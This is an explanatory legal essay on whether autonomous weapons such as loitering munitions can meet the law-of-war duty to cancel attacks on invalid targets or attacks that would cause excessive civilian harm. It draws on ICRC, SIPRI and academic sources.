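# Cancelling an attack by an autonomous weapon: invalid targets and excessive civilian harm

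## The duty to cancel an attack and its two grounds

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. This definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It covers naval mines, the automatic guns that warships carry against incoming missiles, and some of the drones that circle over a battlefield until their sensors detect a target. Apart from the treaties on mines, the law of war (also called international humanitarian law) has few rules specific to such weapons, and the general rules on attacks apply to them as they do to artillery or aircraft. One of those rules requires attackers to call off an attack if they learn that the target is not a military one or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians.

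The duty to cancel an attack appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs international armed conflicts. Most states are parties to it, including Russia and China. The United States signed but never ratified it, and India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey are also not parties. Several of these states are among the main makers of armed drones. Customary law still binds them and includes its own version of the duty. It consists of rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The US Air Force copied the treaty's wording of the duty into a pamphlet in 1976, before states adopted the Protocol.

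### The wording of the duty

Article 57(2)(a) sets out the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Before launch, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and has no special protection. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

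Sub-paragraph (b) contains the duty to cancel, which has two grounds. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is invalid, meaning that the objective "is not a military one or is subject to special protection". The same applies if the attack can be expected to cause incidental harm (death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects) that would be "excessive in relation to the ...".

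Unlike sub-paragraph (a), this text does not name who must cancel the attack. This matters because in a modern force the people who plan an attack are often not the people who carry it out. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads the duty as personal, falling on any member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners did not know. Several delegations at the drafting conference had worried about the burden on junior officers, and Britain declared on ratifying that the duty binds only those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. In a speech on precautions published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), the speaker applies much the same test but finds no basis in the treaty for a cut-off by rank. Taken alone, the test has an odd result for autonomous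 weapons, because the fewer controls a weapon has, the fewer people the duty binds once it is in the air. The duties in sub-paragraph (a), including the one on the choice of weapon, would still bind whoever sent it.

Cancelling an attack means abandoning it, and suspending it means pausing it while someone checks. NATO did both over Kosovo on 14 April 1999. Quéguiner recounts that after a series of strikes on a convoy, NATO planners began to doubt that the vehicles were military. They suspended further attacks for more than twenty minutes while a slower aircraft inspected the convoy, then cancelled them when its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones.

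How late either step remains possible depends on the weapon. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, notes that nobody can recall a fired artillery shell, so the duty ends in practice at launch. A crew can sometimes steer a laser-guided bomb away as it falls. Some cruise missiles fly for more than an hour and a half, and their design determines whether anyone can divert them. The time between launch and impact can be longer still for a loitering munition, which circles over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in striking it. Jensen's example is the Israeli Harpy NG, which attacks enemy radars and can stay airborne for up to nine hours.

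The words "becomes apparent" set a threshold of knowledge. At the drafting conference, Brazil wanted to replace them with "if they perceive". Participants treated "apparent" and "evident" as equivalents, and Brazil finally said that it understood "apparent" as "becoming aware". On that understanding, sub-paragraph (b) does not by itself oblige anyone to seek information. That obligation comes from the duty to verify in sub-paragraph (a). In the ICRC's view, this duty continues past the planning stage, so attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

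When a pilot is over the target, it is easy to say to whom a fact must be "apparent". But a munition's camera may register a red cross on a roof that no person ever sees. The drafters spoke of awareness and had people in mind, so it is at least open to argument whether a reading in an onboard computer can make anything "apparent" in the treaty's sense.

The customary version of this duty is Rule 19 in the ICRC's catalogue. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* says that each party to a conflict must "do everything feasible to cancel or suspend" an attack on either ground. The rule applies in both civil and international wars. It omits the treaty's wording on special protection, which other customary rules cover. More importantly, it requires parties only to do everything feasible, whereas the treaty, read literally, requires that the attack be cancelled or suspended.

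In this branch of law, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the moment, humanitarian and military. A radio link to a drone, for example, may be feasible one day but not the next, when the enemy is jamming. *Precautions in attack*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook, lists factors that include the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, the proximity of civilians, the safety of the attacker's own troops and the availability of alternatives. An attacker who had no way to stop an attack is therefore not at fault under Rule 19 for failing to stop it. But "everything feasible" arguably also covers whether the attacker could have chosen a weapon that allowed stopping.

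### Invalid targets

An invalid target is a person or object that an attacker may not strike because it is civilian or specially protected. For objects, Article 52 of the Protocol defines a military objective as one that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. An object that fails either condition is a civilian object.

An object can make this contribution through its nature, location, use or purpose. Tanks, warships and military radars contribute by their nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a hotel by its use while troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. Only objects that are military by nature keep their status more or less steadily. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle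 is a military objective while it does that work and becomes civilian again afterwards, although its shape and engine have not changed. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The Protocol also requires attackers to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is civilian if they are unsure whether the enemy is putting it to military use.

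Special protection can apply even to military objectives. Attackers must not breach a dam that is a military objective if doing so could release the water and cause severe losses among civilians, with narrow exceptions for dams in regular and direct support of military operations. A separate rule protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In each of these cases, the ground for cancelling is what the target is or what condition it is in. The attacker's gain from destroying it matters only where military advantage is part of the definition of a military objective.

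### Excessive incidental harm

The other ground applies when the target is lawful. The proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule therefore allows some civilian deaths, but it sets no maximum number and no fixed ratio for weighing lives or houses against a military gain such as destroying a tank.

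"Expected" and "anticipated" make this a judgement about the future. An attack may therefore break the rule even if by luck it kills no one, and it does not break the rule by causing many deaths that nobody could have foreseen. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as the effects on a hospital when a strike cuts its power. The advantage weighed against this harm must be "concrete and direct", meaning substantial and fairly close rather than speculative.

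States have long disagreed about how much of an attack to consider when assessing its military advantage. Britain, France, Germany and several others hold that the relevant advantage is that of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this view within limits, which it illustrates with loitering weapons. If a force launches them against radars as part of a larger air attack on the enemy's air defences, it may assess each strike's advantage by what the strike contributes to that attack. If there is no such connection, it must assess each strike separately.

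The value of destroying a radar can therefore change within minutes, even if nothing changes at the radar itself. If headquarters calls off the air raid, destroying the radar is worth less, and civilian harm that was acceptable at noon may be excessive by 12:15. People or sensors at the scene are best placed to see who would get hurt, while the people who know what the strike is for, and so can judge its value, are usually elsewhere.

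### From activation to strike

A person using a rifle or an ordinary bomb chooses where and when force will land. An autonomous weapon instead strikes in response to sensor readings, as described in a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British organisation Article 36. Once a person activates it, the weapon can act within some area and period of time. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as weight, heat, sound or a radar signal. A computer, or a spring in a simple mine, compares the measurement with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers a strike. If the two match and the system's other conditions allow it, the weapon strikes without anyone checking the reading.

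A target profile only approximates what the designers had in mind. In the paper's illustration, an anti-vehicle mine has the profile "pressure greater than 150 kilograms", which is meant to match military vehicles but also matches a farmer's tractor. The objects that match a profile therefore only partly overlap with those the user intends to hit. A broad profile includes objects that nobody meant to strike, and a narrow one misses real targets whose readings are slightly off. Ordinary profiles like this one also contain nothing about what is next to the target, although Moyes allows that future profiles might include some of the context.

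Because something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the strike, the user has to decide with less information than a gunner or a pilot normally has. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) conclude in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that those who configure and deploy such a weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place, timing or circumstances of the strike. The ICRC says that users do not choose the specific object that will trigger a strike and probably will not know what it is.

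How long the duty to cancel lasts depends on when an "attack" begins, and views differ on this. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins at activation, so the user must judge at that moment every strike that could follow, allowing for foreseeable changes. The duty to cancel would then last for the weapon's whole flight. If an attack begins only when a signal matches the target profile, there may be only seconds to cancel it.

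A weapon can have a cancelling function, which consists of the sensors, software and controls that let it break off an attack after activation, by itself or on command. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and a munition out of radio contact is much like a mine in this respect.

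### One munition and two radars

Suppose that an officer activates a loitering munition for two hours over a fixed area to strike the enemy's air-defence radars. The target profile is the signal of a radar type that the enemy is known to have. Before launch, the officer's staff studied the area and concluded that the radars in it were military and stood in open country, away from any civilians. That conclusion is a prior assessment, which is a judgement made before launch about whether an attack is lawful. Whoever or whatever carries out the attack then relies on it. The officer knows the area's boundaries, the time limit and the target profile, but not which radar crew will switch on its set, or exactly where and when.

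In the weather-radar case, a signal that matches the profile comes from a civilian weather radar. The mistake is possible because weather radars and some air-defence radars transmit on similar frequencies. This one serves the public forecast and nothing else, so it is an invalid target. (If the enemy's air force were planning its sorties with the data, the radar might be a military objective by use, and its signal would be exactly the same.)

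In the column case, the radar is military and the profile has worked as its designers intended. Since the launch, however, a column of displaced people has come up the road and stopped beside the radar. The radar is still a lawful target, but whether a strike on it would be lawful now depends on how many people are there, how far the warhead's fragments fly, and how much losing the radar would weaken the enemy at that moment.

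Many writers on autonomous weapons hold that a force may use the munition only if it can break off its attack on the weather radar. Many also hold that breaking off the attack in the column case is a different kind of task, one that is very hard or impossible to program because it requires a judgement about what is excessive. Some who accept both claims deny that the second rules the weapon out, since the soldiers who carry out attacks also often rely on other people's earlier assessments.

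## The case that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel against an invalid target

Support for a function that cancels attacks on invalid targets extends beyond people who want to ban autonomous weapons. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, thinks such weapons might one day comply with the law better than soldiers do, partly because a machine has no fear or hatred. But in a talk summarised in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), he said the duty to interrupt an unlawful attack means that the weapon must be designed to be "as good as a human being" at perceiving changes in its surroundings.

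Jensen argues that no rule requires human judgement in choosing targets, but that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, either on evidence from outside or on evidence it develops internally. Evidence from outside might be a radio message that a signal belongs to the weather service. States would test for the ability to cancel or suspend in their weapons review, the legal check they must carry out before adopting a new weapon. Jensen's wording leaves open whether a weapon must be able to act on both kinds of evidence or only one. This matters if the enemy jams the radio, because a munition that can cancel only on command then cannot cancel at all.

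Neither lawyer says much about why the law requires this. Sari (2026) gives a fuller argument in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starting from the duty to verify targets. Verification consists of four tasks. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable that information is, decides whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirms that the object in the weapon's path is the one it assessed. Sari calls the last task individuation.

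The duty therefore concerns particular objects. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. Sari finds this reading in the treaty's words ("the objectives to be attacked"), in military manuals and in war-crimes judgments. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander at Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to accept that attacks were lawful just because of the kind of zone in which they took place.

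When an officer activates a loitering munition, there is not yet a specific object to verify as a valid target. Some of the verification therefore has to happen after launch, and if no person is in contact with the munition, only the munition can do it. This verification is useful only if the munition doesn't strike when the target is invalid or too doubtful, which is most of what a cancelling function does.

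The duty to verify is a firmer basis for this requirement than the duty to cancel, because it avoids the question of whether anything can "become apparent" to a computer. It binds the people who plan the attack, and they breach it if they leave part of the checking to a munition that cannot do it.

The ICRC would dispute the premise. It holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, so it wants the user to judge every possible strike when activating the weapon. Sari replies that nobody can classify an object that the weapon has not found yet. The ICRC would then have to either accept that machines do some of the verifying or conclude that no autonomous weapon is ever lawful, which it does not believe.

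That dilemma seems overstated, because a user can sometimes know in advance that anything matching the target profile will be a valid target. A warship's crew in an empty stretch of sea may know that anything approaching at twice the speed of sound is a hostile missile. The ICRC notes that forces have mostly used autonomous weapons in such settings, against missiles, radars and warships and generally with no civilians around, but that these constraints are now loosening. As they loosen, users can be sure of less in advance, and more depends on whether the weapon can reject invalid targets.

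### Munitions that nobody can recall

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, proposed that there must always be a means of rapidly suspending or aborting an attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that projectiles have by their nature been impossible to stop "since the first time a human hurled a rock in anger". They argued that a general requirement to be able to abort is infeasible, has no precedent, and would outlaw whole classes of accepted weapons, going back to the sling. Jensen quotes their argument with approval just before requiring autonomous weapons to have this ability, and does not explain why they should be treated differently.

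The objection is strong. A gunner may lawfully fire a shell that will land where the gunner aimed it, no matter who has since walked there. A munition that at least compares its target with a profile seems better than that, and a rule against such munitions might lead armies to go back to shells.

Cancelling functions have more precedent than Horowitz and Scharre suggest, however. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines banned anchored mines that do not become harmless when they break loose, and torpedoes that do not become harmless when they miss. States thereby required a crude cancelling function in weapons that would otherwise stay dangerous after the user had lost control of them.

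The usual reply to the objection is that an autonomous weapon differs from a shell because hours may pass after the last human decision and no person chose the specific target. The Washington think tank CNAS (2016), summarising a brief by Scharre and Sayler, writes that a weapon's freedom to select targets over a wide area raises new legal, ethical and safety questions.

The problem arises when a long delay before impact is combined with the lack of a chosen target. Nobody has then checked the object itself, and people's knowledge of the general state of the area may be hours out of date. Either condition alone is not enough. A cruise missile may fly for over an hour towards a fixed building, but few lawyers would call it unlawful merely because its crew cannot divert it. People chose the building, and in most cases its use will not change during the flight. A gunner who fires a homing round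 into a column of tanks does not choose which tank it hits, but has good reason to believe that everything there is a tank.

Sari similarly distinguishes the Harpy from an ordinary anti-radar missile. Both home in on radar signals, but a crew fires the missile at a radar it has already found and relies on the seeker only for accuracy. A crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where a radar is.

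Mines are a difficult case for this reply. Nobody chooses the particular vehicle that sets off a mine, which may happen months after the mine is laid. Many mines are lawful even though nothing can cancel them, and a defender of unrecallable weapons can fairly point to this. But states have put mines under special treaty rules largely because mines stay dangerous without anyone choosing the victim, so the example also supports requiring that weapons be able to cancel.

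Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, gives a different argument against the requirement. In Wood's example, an enemy headquarters in a city has five to ten civilian staff inside. The attacker can bomb the building, which would kill everyone in it, or send in an armed autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well but weapons less well. The drone will probably shoot three to five of the civilians by mistake, because its software confuses mops with rifles and telephone receivers with pistols. Wood argues that using the drone is lawful, and that bombing the building instead would be illegal because it would kill more civilians. On Wood's account, a drone is not an agent and cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense. The only act to judge is that of the person who directed it at a military objective, just as with the bomb.

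This argument is persuasive for the headquarters, but only because a person picked it. Any mistakes the drone makes are confined to a building that someone has verified as a military objective. A loitering munition's target isn't inside a verified building, so if the object that matches the profile is a weather radar, the strike hits no military objective.

Wood's example shows that a weapon that sometimes fails to reject an invalid target may still be lawful if every available alternative is worse, so the requirement cannot be that the weapon never fails. A more defensible requirement is that the weapon must be able to reject invalid targets with an error rate its user can justify for the area and the mission. The weapon would not need this ability if the user already had good grounds to believe that nothing invalid in the area would match the target profile.

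### Weapons with poorer sensors

A duty that arises only when something "becomes apparent" seems to favour attackers who do not look. On a literal reading, the user of a cheaper munition that detects only radio signals is responsible for less than the user of one with a camera, because only the camera might detect a red cross on a roof.

Part of Wood's account appears to support this. Under a rule dating from a war-crimes trial at Nuremberg, attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the enemy before firing, so they must spare soldiers who are plainly out of the fight, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot tell who is wounded and is not required to. Likewise, an autonomous weapon's sensors and its distance from the target determine how far its user can expect it to recognise soldiers who are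 out of the fight.

The loophole is limited because the duties to verify targets and to choose weapons with care apply before launch, when the staff know what the munition cannot detect. Sassòli says that feasible precautions are those available to the people using the machine, whatever the machine's own options are. Sari thinks people must take part in verifying a target if they can do so more reliably than the weapon, other things being equal. Wood also accepts that a commander may use a weapon with poor sensors on fewer missions, though a critical mission might justify the risk. A commander who has munitions both with and without a camera therefore needs a good reason to send one without a camera into a town.

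A force that has only the cheaper munition is in a different position, because it cannot feasibly use equipment it does not have. Sassòli's test would help here if it were clearer. "As good as a human being" could mean as good as a soldier standing near the radar, which few munitions could match. It could also mean as good as the artillery crew that would otherwise shell the radar from twenty kilometres away and may perceive nothing at the point of impact.

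Sassòli wants to compare the weapon with the average soldier for each attack, and says the parameters of that comparison still have to be set. The weapon should probably be compared with the people who would carry out the same attack by the other means available. This standard is low where the alternative is an artillery shell, because a shell generally can't be called off once it has been fired.

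### From detection to breaking off

A function that cancels attacks on invalid targets is mostly a series of comparisons, any of which can end the attack. Once the munition's sensor detects something, the onboard computer classifies it by scoring how well the reading matches the target profile. If the score is above a confidence threshold that people set before launch, the munition turns towards the object; otherwise it keeps searching.

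As the munition approaches, it measures the target again, usually with a better view. If the score drops below the threshold or the signal disappears, it breaks off the attack. It can do this only while it has enough time and distance left to pull out of its dive. At 100 metres per second, a munition 300 metres from the radar is three seconds from impact.

After breaking off an attack, the weapon can resume circling, return to its user if it is recoverable, or destroy itself. The user has to plan for self-destruction too, because fragments from a warhead that explodes over a village can kill people there.

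The Harpy can already cancel an attack in a simple way. According to its manufacturer, as reported by Sari, the munition compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match and aborts automatically if the radar stops emitting before impact. It aborts because it has lost the signal, not because it has recognised an invalid target. The abort would therefore spare a military crew that switched off its radar to hide, but it would not stop an attack on a weather radar that kept transmitting.

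Rafael's SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, is a guided bomb that compares camera images with features its software has learned for each type of target. A pilot normally assigns it a particular target. Sari considers what would happen if a force sent such a weapon to search an area and find its own targets. The weapon would rely on the learned features in place of the legally relevant ones, so it would be only as reliable as the link between them. For instance, if the software had learned to recognise artillery partly by its camouflage netting, it could mistake a farmer's netting for artillery.

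The confidence threshold corresponds to the legal rule that attackers must presume civilian status in case of doubt. Sari argues that a weapon implements this rule if it holds its fire below a set level of confidence, and that the remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level. States do not agree on a level. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, attackers should seek more information even if there is only slight doubt. Britain presumes civilian status only when the doubt is "substantial", Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain refer to reasonable certainty.

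Somebody has to turn one of these phrases into a number. Sari also thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake, so no fixed level is right. If so, whoever sets a threshold before launch is already making a judgement about the target's military value.

A higher threshold would not save the weather radar if its signal matches the profile. The software might report 99% confidence and be correct about the signal. To reject this target, the munition needs information from outside the profile. NATO forces keep a no-strike list of places they must not attack, and designers could store those coordinates in the munition and program it not to strike near them, though this would protect only the places on the list.

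*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that protected places transmit a signal. A hospital, for example, would have a radar beacon. An approaching weapon would use the beacon's signal and its own satellite position to work out where the hospital was. It would then look up the hospital's position in a database and query an electronic tag on the site. If the tag answered, the weapon would stop its attack and leave the protected zone.

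Wounded and surrendering people carry no beacons, so the proposal is to train software on drone footage to recognise their condition, partly from posture. The weapon would then either prompt an operator to decide whether to abort, or abort and disarm by itself. Hinck and colleagues present this design without test results, and they describe ways to defeat it. A force could put beacons on buildings that have no right to protection, jam a hospital's signal, or disable the feature in its own weapons and blame a software failure.

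### Error rates and what a review can test

A weapon that rarely makes mistakes can still strike many wrong objects if real targets are scarce. In an invented example, munitions examine 1,000 objects in an area, 50 of which are enemy radars, and strike everything they classify as a radar.

If the software recognises 95% of the 50 radars, it selects 47.5 of them on average. If it also mistakes 2% of the 950 other objects for radars, it selects 19 of those, and about 29% of strikes are wrong (19 ÷ (19 + 47.5)). If a higher threshold reduces the false alarms to 0.2% but also reduces detection to 80%, the munitions strike 40 radars and 1.9 other objects, so about 4.5% of strikes are wrong. However, ten radars then survive instead of two or three.

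| Radars among 1,000 objects | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Radars struck | Other objects struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| 50 | 80% | 0.2% | 40 | 1.9 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 4.75 | 19.9 | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.2% | 4 | 2 | 33% |

The last two rows use the same software in an area with only five radars. At the lower threshold, about four strikes in five are now wrong. By Norway's standard, that munition would pass on average in the area with fifty radars, where a selected object is more likely than not a radar, and fail in the other. (Not every wrong strike harms civilians, since some of the other objects may be army lorries or rocks.)

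A second check before impact might greatly reduce wrong strikes or not reduce them at all, depending on whether it repeats the first check's errors. If its errors were independent of those in the first check, and its rates were again 95% and 2%, the share of wrong strikes in the first row would fall from 29% to under 1%. But an object that passes the first check because it resembles the target, such as a weather radar on the same frequency, will probably pass the second as well. A different kind of sensor, such as a camera added to a radio receiver, is more likely to catch the mistake than a second reading from the same sensor.

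Jensen relies on weapons reviews, but this limits what they can settle. Reviewers can measure detection and false-alarm rates, but the share of wrong strikes also depends on what is in the area, which only the user can estimate before each mission. Even showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 trials on objects that are not targets, without a single false alarm, and the result would hold only for objects like those tested. Participants at the ICRC's 2014 meeting noted that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. Jensen adds that states do not always carry out their reviews, and that weapons that adapt in use need further reviews.

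There is little public evidence on real weapons. Sari (2026) relies on manufacturers' descriptions of the Harpy and the SPICE-250 and gives no error rates. Wood (2025) reported that machines can match clothing to an enemy uniform and that some autonomous platforms can recognise gestures of surrender, but did not say how often they make mistakes. A brochure that lists an abort feature shows that the weapon can break off an attack, but without detection and false-alarm rates for stated conditions, an outsider cannot tell whether the weapon is closer to the first or second row of the table.

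### Whether an invalid target is a question of fact

People who think an invalid target is the easy ground for cancelling an attack usually say that a target's validity depends on facts. Sassòli holds that the law on targeting as a whole requires an objective assessment of facts and no subjective value judgements. Wood writes that in a war between regular armies, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is often "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition", such as identifying a tank, a fighter jet or a bunker. According to Sari, the ICRC holds instead that the status of people and objects depends on context and values that a generalised target profile cannot capture.

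Wood is mostly right about tanks and fighter jets. Wood acknowledges that an anti-tank weapon may strike heavy construction vehicles, but that is a mistake about what the object is, which better sensors can reduce.

Objects that are military only because of how they are used are harder for an autonomous weapon to identify. Evidence that the air force relies on a weather radar, for example, is more likely to come from intercepted messages or an informant than from the radar's signal, and a munition can't get information from either of those sources unless someone passes it on.

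People who fight without uniforms raise a similar difficulty. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A camera may show someone aiming a rifle, but a lookout with a mobile phone looks like anyone else with a phone. Wood argues that a cautious program would treat all such people as civilians until there was conclusive evidence that they were taking part. This suits a cancelling function well, because the weapon can cancel when there is doubt, without establishing that someone is a civilian. The drawback for the attacker is that some valid targets will not be hit.

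Surrender is easier to recognise than critics often assume, because the Protocol protects an enemy who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. Wood points out that attackers do not have to guess what anyone is thinking. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, ships lower their flags, and aircraft waggle their wings. A suitable sensor can register all of these signals, but a receiver tuned to radar pulses would miss a radar crew standing with their hands up while the radar kept transmitting. Even against regular forces in high-intensity conflict, Sassòli would not deploy autonomous weapons until they could sense who was surrendering or otherwise out of the fight.

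Wounds are harder to judge. The law protects a wounded soldier only if the wound has left them unable to defend themselves. A soldier who has lost a leg but is still shooting remains a lawful target, while one lying motionless in a ditch may be unconscious or waiting in ambush. The drone pictures that Hinck and colleagues collected include both wounded and hiding soldiers. Software would have to tell them apart from above, sometimes in the dark, which even a person watching the same video might be unable to do.

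The definition of a military objective also requires a "definite military advantage", which can change over time. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, says that a weapon would need constant updates on military advantage even to determine what is a military objective. Britain's military manual, which Sari cites, gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. The building may look the same after the move.

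This ground for cancelling therefore depends on more than what a sensor can register, but it is still a more limited question than whether harm to civilians would be excessive. The definition requires only a definite advantage, and a working air-defence radar in the middle of a war will usually meet that requirement for hours at a time. Staff can decide this in advance for a whole class of targets, then either set a short time limit on the munition or send it a single command if their assessment changes. Neither the staff nor the munition has to weigh that advantage against the lives of the people next to the radar, a comparison that the column case requires.

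## The case that cancelling for excessive harm cannot be programmed

In the column case, a munition that decides by itself whether to break off its attack must weigh the likely deaths of displaced people against the value of destroying a radar. Many writers doubt that software can do this. After its 2014 meeting, the ICRC wrote that current technology could not produce software capable of the qualitative judgements that the law on attacks requires, and that such software was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, still holds that applying the proportionality rule requires complex and contextual judgement. The philosopher Zając reports that the moral version of the rule is considered a major and perhaps insurmountable obstacle to the ethical use of autonomous weapons, and reviews three possible solutions.

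"Cannot be programmed" may mean that the task is difficult, that it is impossible with present technology, or that it will always be impossible. Critics use at least four arguments, often in the same paragraph, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

Amoroso (2025), in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law*, divides the judgement about excessive harm into three steps. The attacker estimates the expected incidental harm, evaluates the anticipated military advantage, and determines whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Amoroso thinks that only the first step is relatively open to machine processing.

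### Estimating the harm to the column

For this estimate, the munition's computer needs data on how many civilians are near the radar, how far away each one is, what shelter they have and what the warhead does at each distance. Armed forces already have software for the warhead's effects. According to Amoroso, planners use it to reliably calculate blast radius, the spread of fragments, damage to buildings and the risk to people nearby.

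The expected number of deaths is easy to calculate. In an invented example, 40 people are within 30 metres of the radar, where the warhead kills three in ten, and 60 more are between 30 and 60 metres away, where it kills one in twenty. The expected number is 40 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.05 = 15. If 20 of the 40 people closest to the radar are soldiers, whose deaths do not count as incidental harm, the figure falls to 9.

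Getting the inputs is much harder. A munition that detects only radar signals has none of them, so it would dive on the radar beside the column just as it would on one in an empty field. A munition with a camera would need software that could count people at night, through dust and under the canvas of a cart, and then tell the soldiers from the civilians.

At the ICRC's meeting, Darren Ansell spoke about research on decision-making software and described how its errors build up. The software classifies each object with some level of confidence, combines the classifications into an estimate of what is happening, and uses that estimate to plan. If an estimate depends on three independent classifications that are each 90% reliable, all three are correct only 73% of the time. Ansell added that small drones have too little space and power for the sensors and computers such software needs.

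Image recognition has improved greatly since 2014, and computers have shrunk. Counting people in a clear daylight picture is no longer a research problem. But a munition that destroys itself in every strike has to be fairly cheap, which limits what its makers will put in it. Sassòli, who doubts that a machine could make the rest of the judgement without a human, told the same meeting that he could imagine a robot sensing what it needed to evaluate the risk to civilians. Programming the estimate for people within range of the blast is difficult, and how difficult depends mostly on the sensors.

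### A military advantage that changes during the flight

To assess the value of destroying the radar, the munition would need information on the purpose of the strike, whether the air raid it supports is still going ahead, and what other weapons have already hit.

Suppose the enemy has three radars, and the officer has sent a munition against each to open a gap in the air defences for a raid. The radar beside the column is worth much less than it was at launch if the other two munitions have already opened a wide enough gap. If both missed, destroying it may be the last chance to open a gap at all, and so worth much more, but the third munition receives the same signal in either case.

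Sassòli argues that the greatest difficulty for an autonomous weapon in applying the proportionality rule is that the military advantage keeps changing with the commander's plans and the operations of both sides. People would have to update even a perfectly programmed machine constantly. He considers this the most serious legal argument against weapons that remain fully autonomous "over considerable periods of time". The difficulty does not arise if an attack is expected to have no effect on civilians, or a clearly negligible one, because there is then no harm to weigh against the advantage.

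The length of the flight matters because information takes time to go out of date. Suppose that events change the radar's value once every six hours on average and are equally likely to do so at any moment. The chance that the value set at launch still holds after *t* hours is then e^(−t/6). It is 96% after fifteen minutes, 72% after the two hours of the officer's mission, and 22% after the nine hours that a Harpy NG can stay in the air. The rate is invented, and on some days a commander's plans change far more often. Still, the argument is weak against a munition that flies for ten minutes and much stronger against one that circles all day.

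This argument is also about information, and would apply equally to an experienced colonel circling over the radar with a broken radio. It shows that a weapon that has been out of contact for too long cannot make a reliable assessment, because no software can account for a change of plan that nobody has transmitted. It does not show that a program with current figures would weigh them badly.

Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, sees a dilemma in updating the value of targets after launch. If human operators adjust each target's value in real time and transmit it to the weapon, the weapon is arguably under meaningful human control and hardly counts as autonomous. If the weapon adjusts the values itself, its algorithms must be far more sophisticated than a table of values filled in before launch.

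There is a middle option. A munition could receive a message that destroying radars in its area now offers less military advantage, and then find and strike one without anyone choosing or approving the target. It would still be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Amoroso is right, however, that the assessment cannot be final before launch, since attackers must respect proportionality throughout the attack. If the radio link fails, the force has to either rely on an old estimate of the military advantage or have the munition break off the attack.

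### No common unit for lives and radars

Suppose the link works. The munition's computer has an estimate of fifteen civilian deaths and a recent message that destroying the radar would open a gap for the noon raid. The computer still has to determine whether fifteen deaths are excessive relative to that gain.

Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, argues that judging whether harm is excessive is the most difficult part. A weapon would have to value the military advantage, determine how much civilian loss is acceptable, and weigh one against the other in the particular situation. No formula exists for any of this. Wagner cites a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes prosecutor in 2000 and found that nobody can easily assess the value of innocent lives against that of capturing a military objective. Lawyers also disagree on how far the harm must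 outweigh the advantage. Some think the harm must be clearly disproportionate, but Wagner finds no support for that reading in the treaty's wording.

Wagner describes these assessments as qualitative and subjective, and therefore better suited to people than to machines, which are good at quantitative calculation. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, went further at the ICRC's meeting, saying that moral reasoning involves weighing incomparable values against each other, including the value of human life, and that algorithms cannot do this.

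But people have no common unit for lives and radars either, and they still compare them. An officer who would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a radar, but not fifteen, has a limit somewhere between the two without ever having assigned a numerical value to a life. A programmer can easily store such a limit as a number. But nobody can calculate it from facts about warheads and radars, however much data they collect, because those facts don't determine how much weight lives should have.

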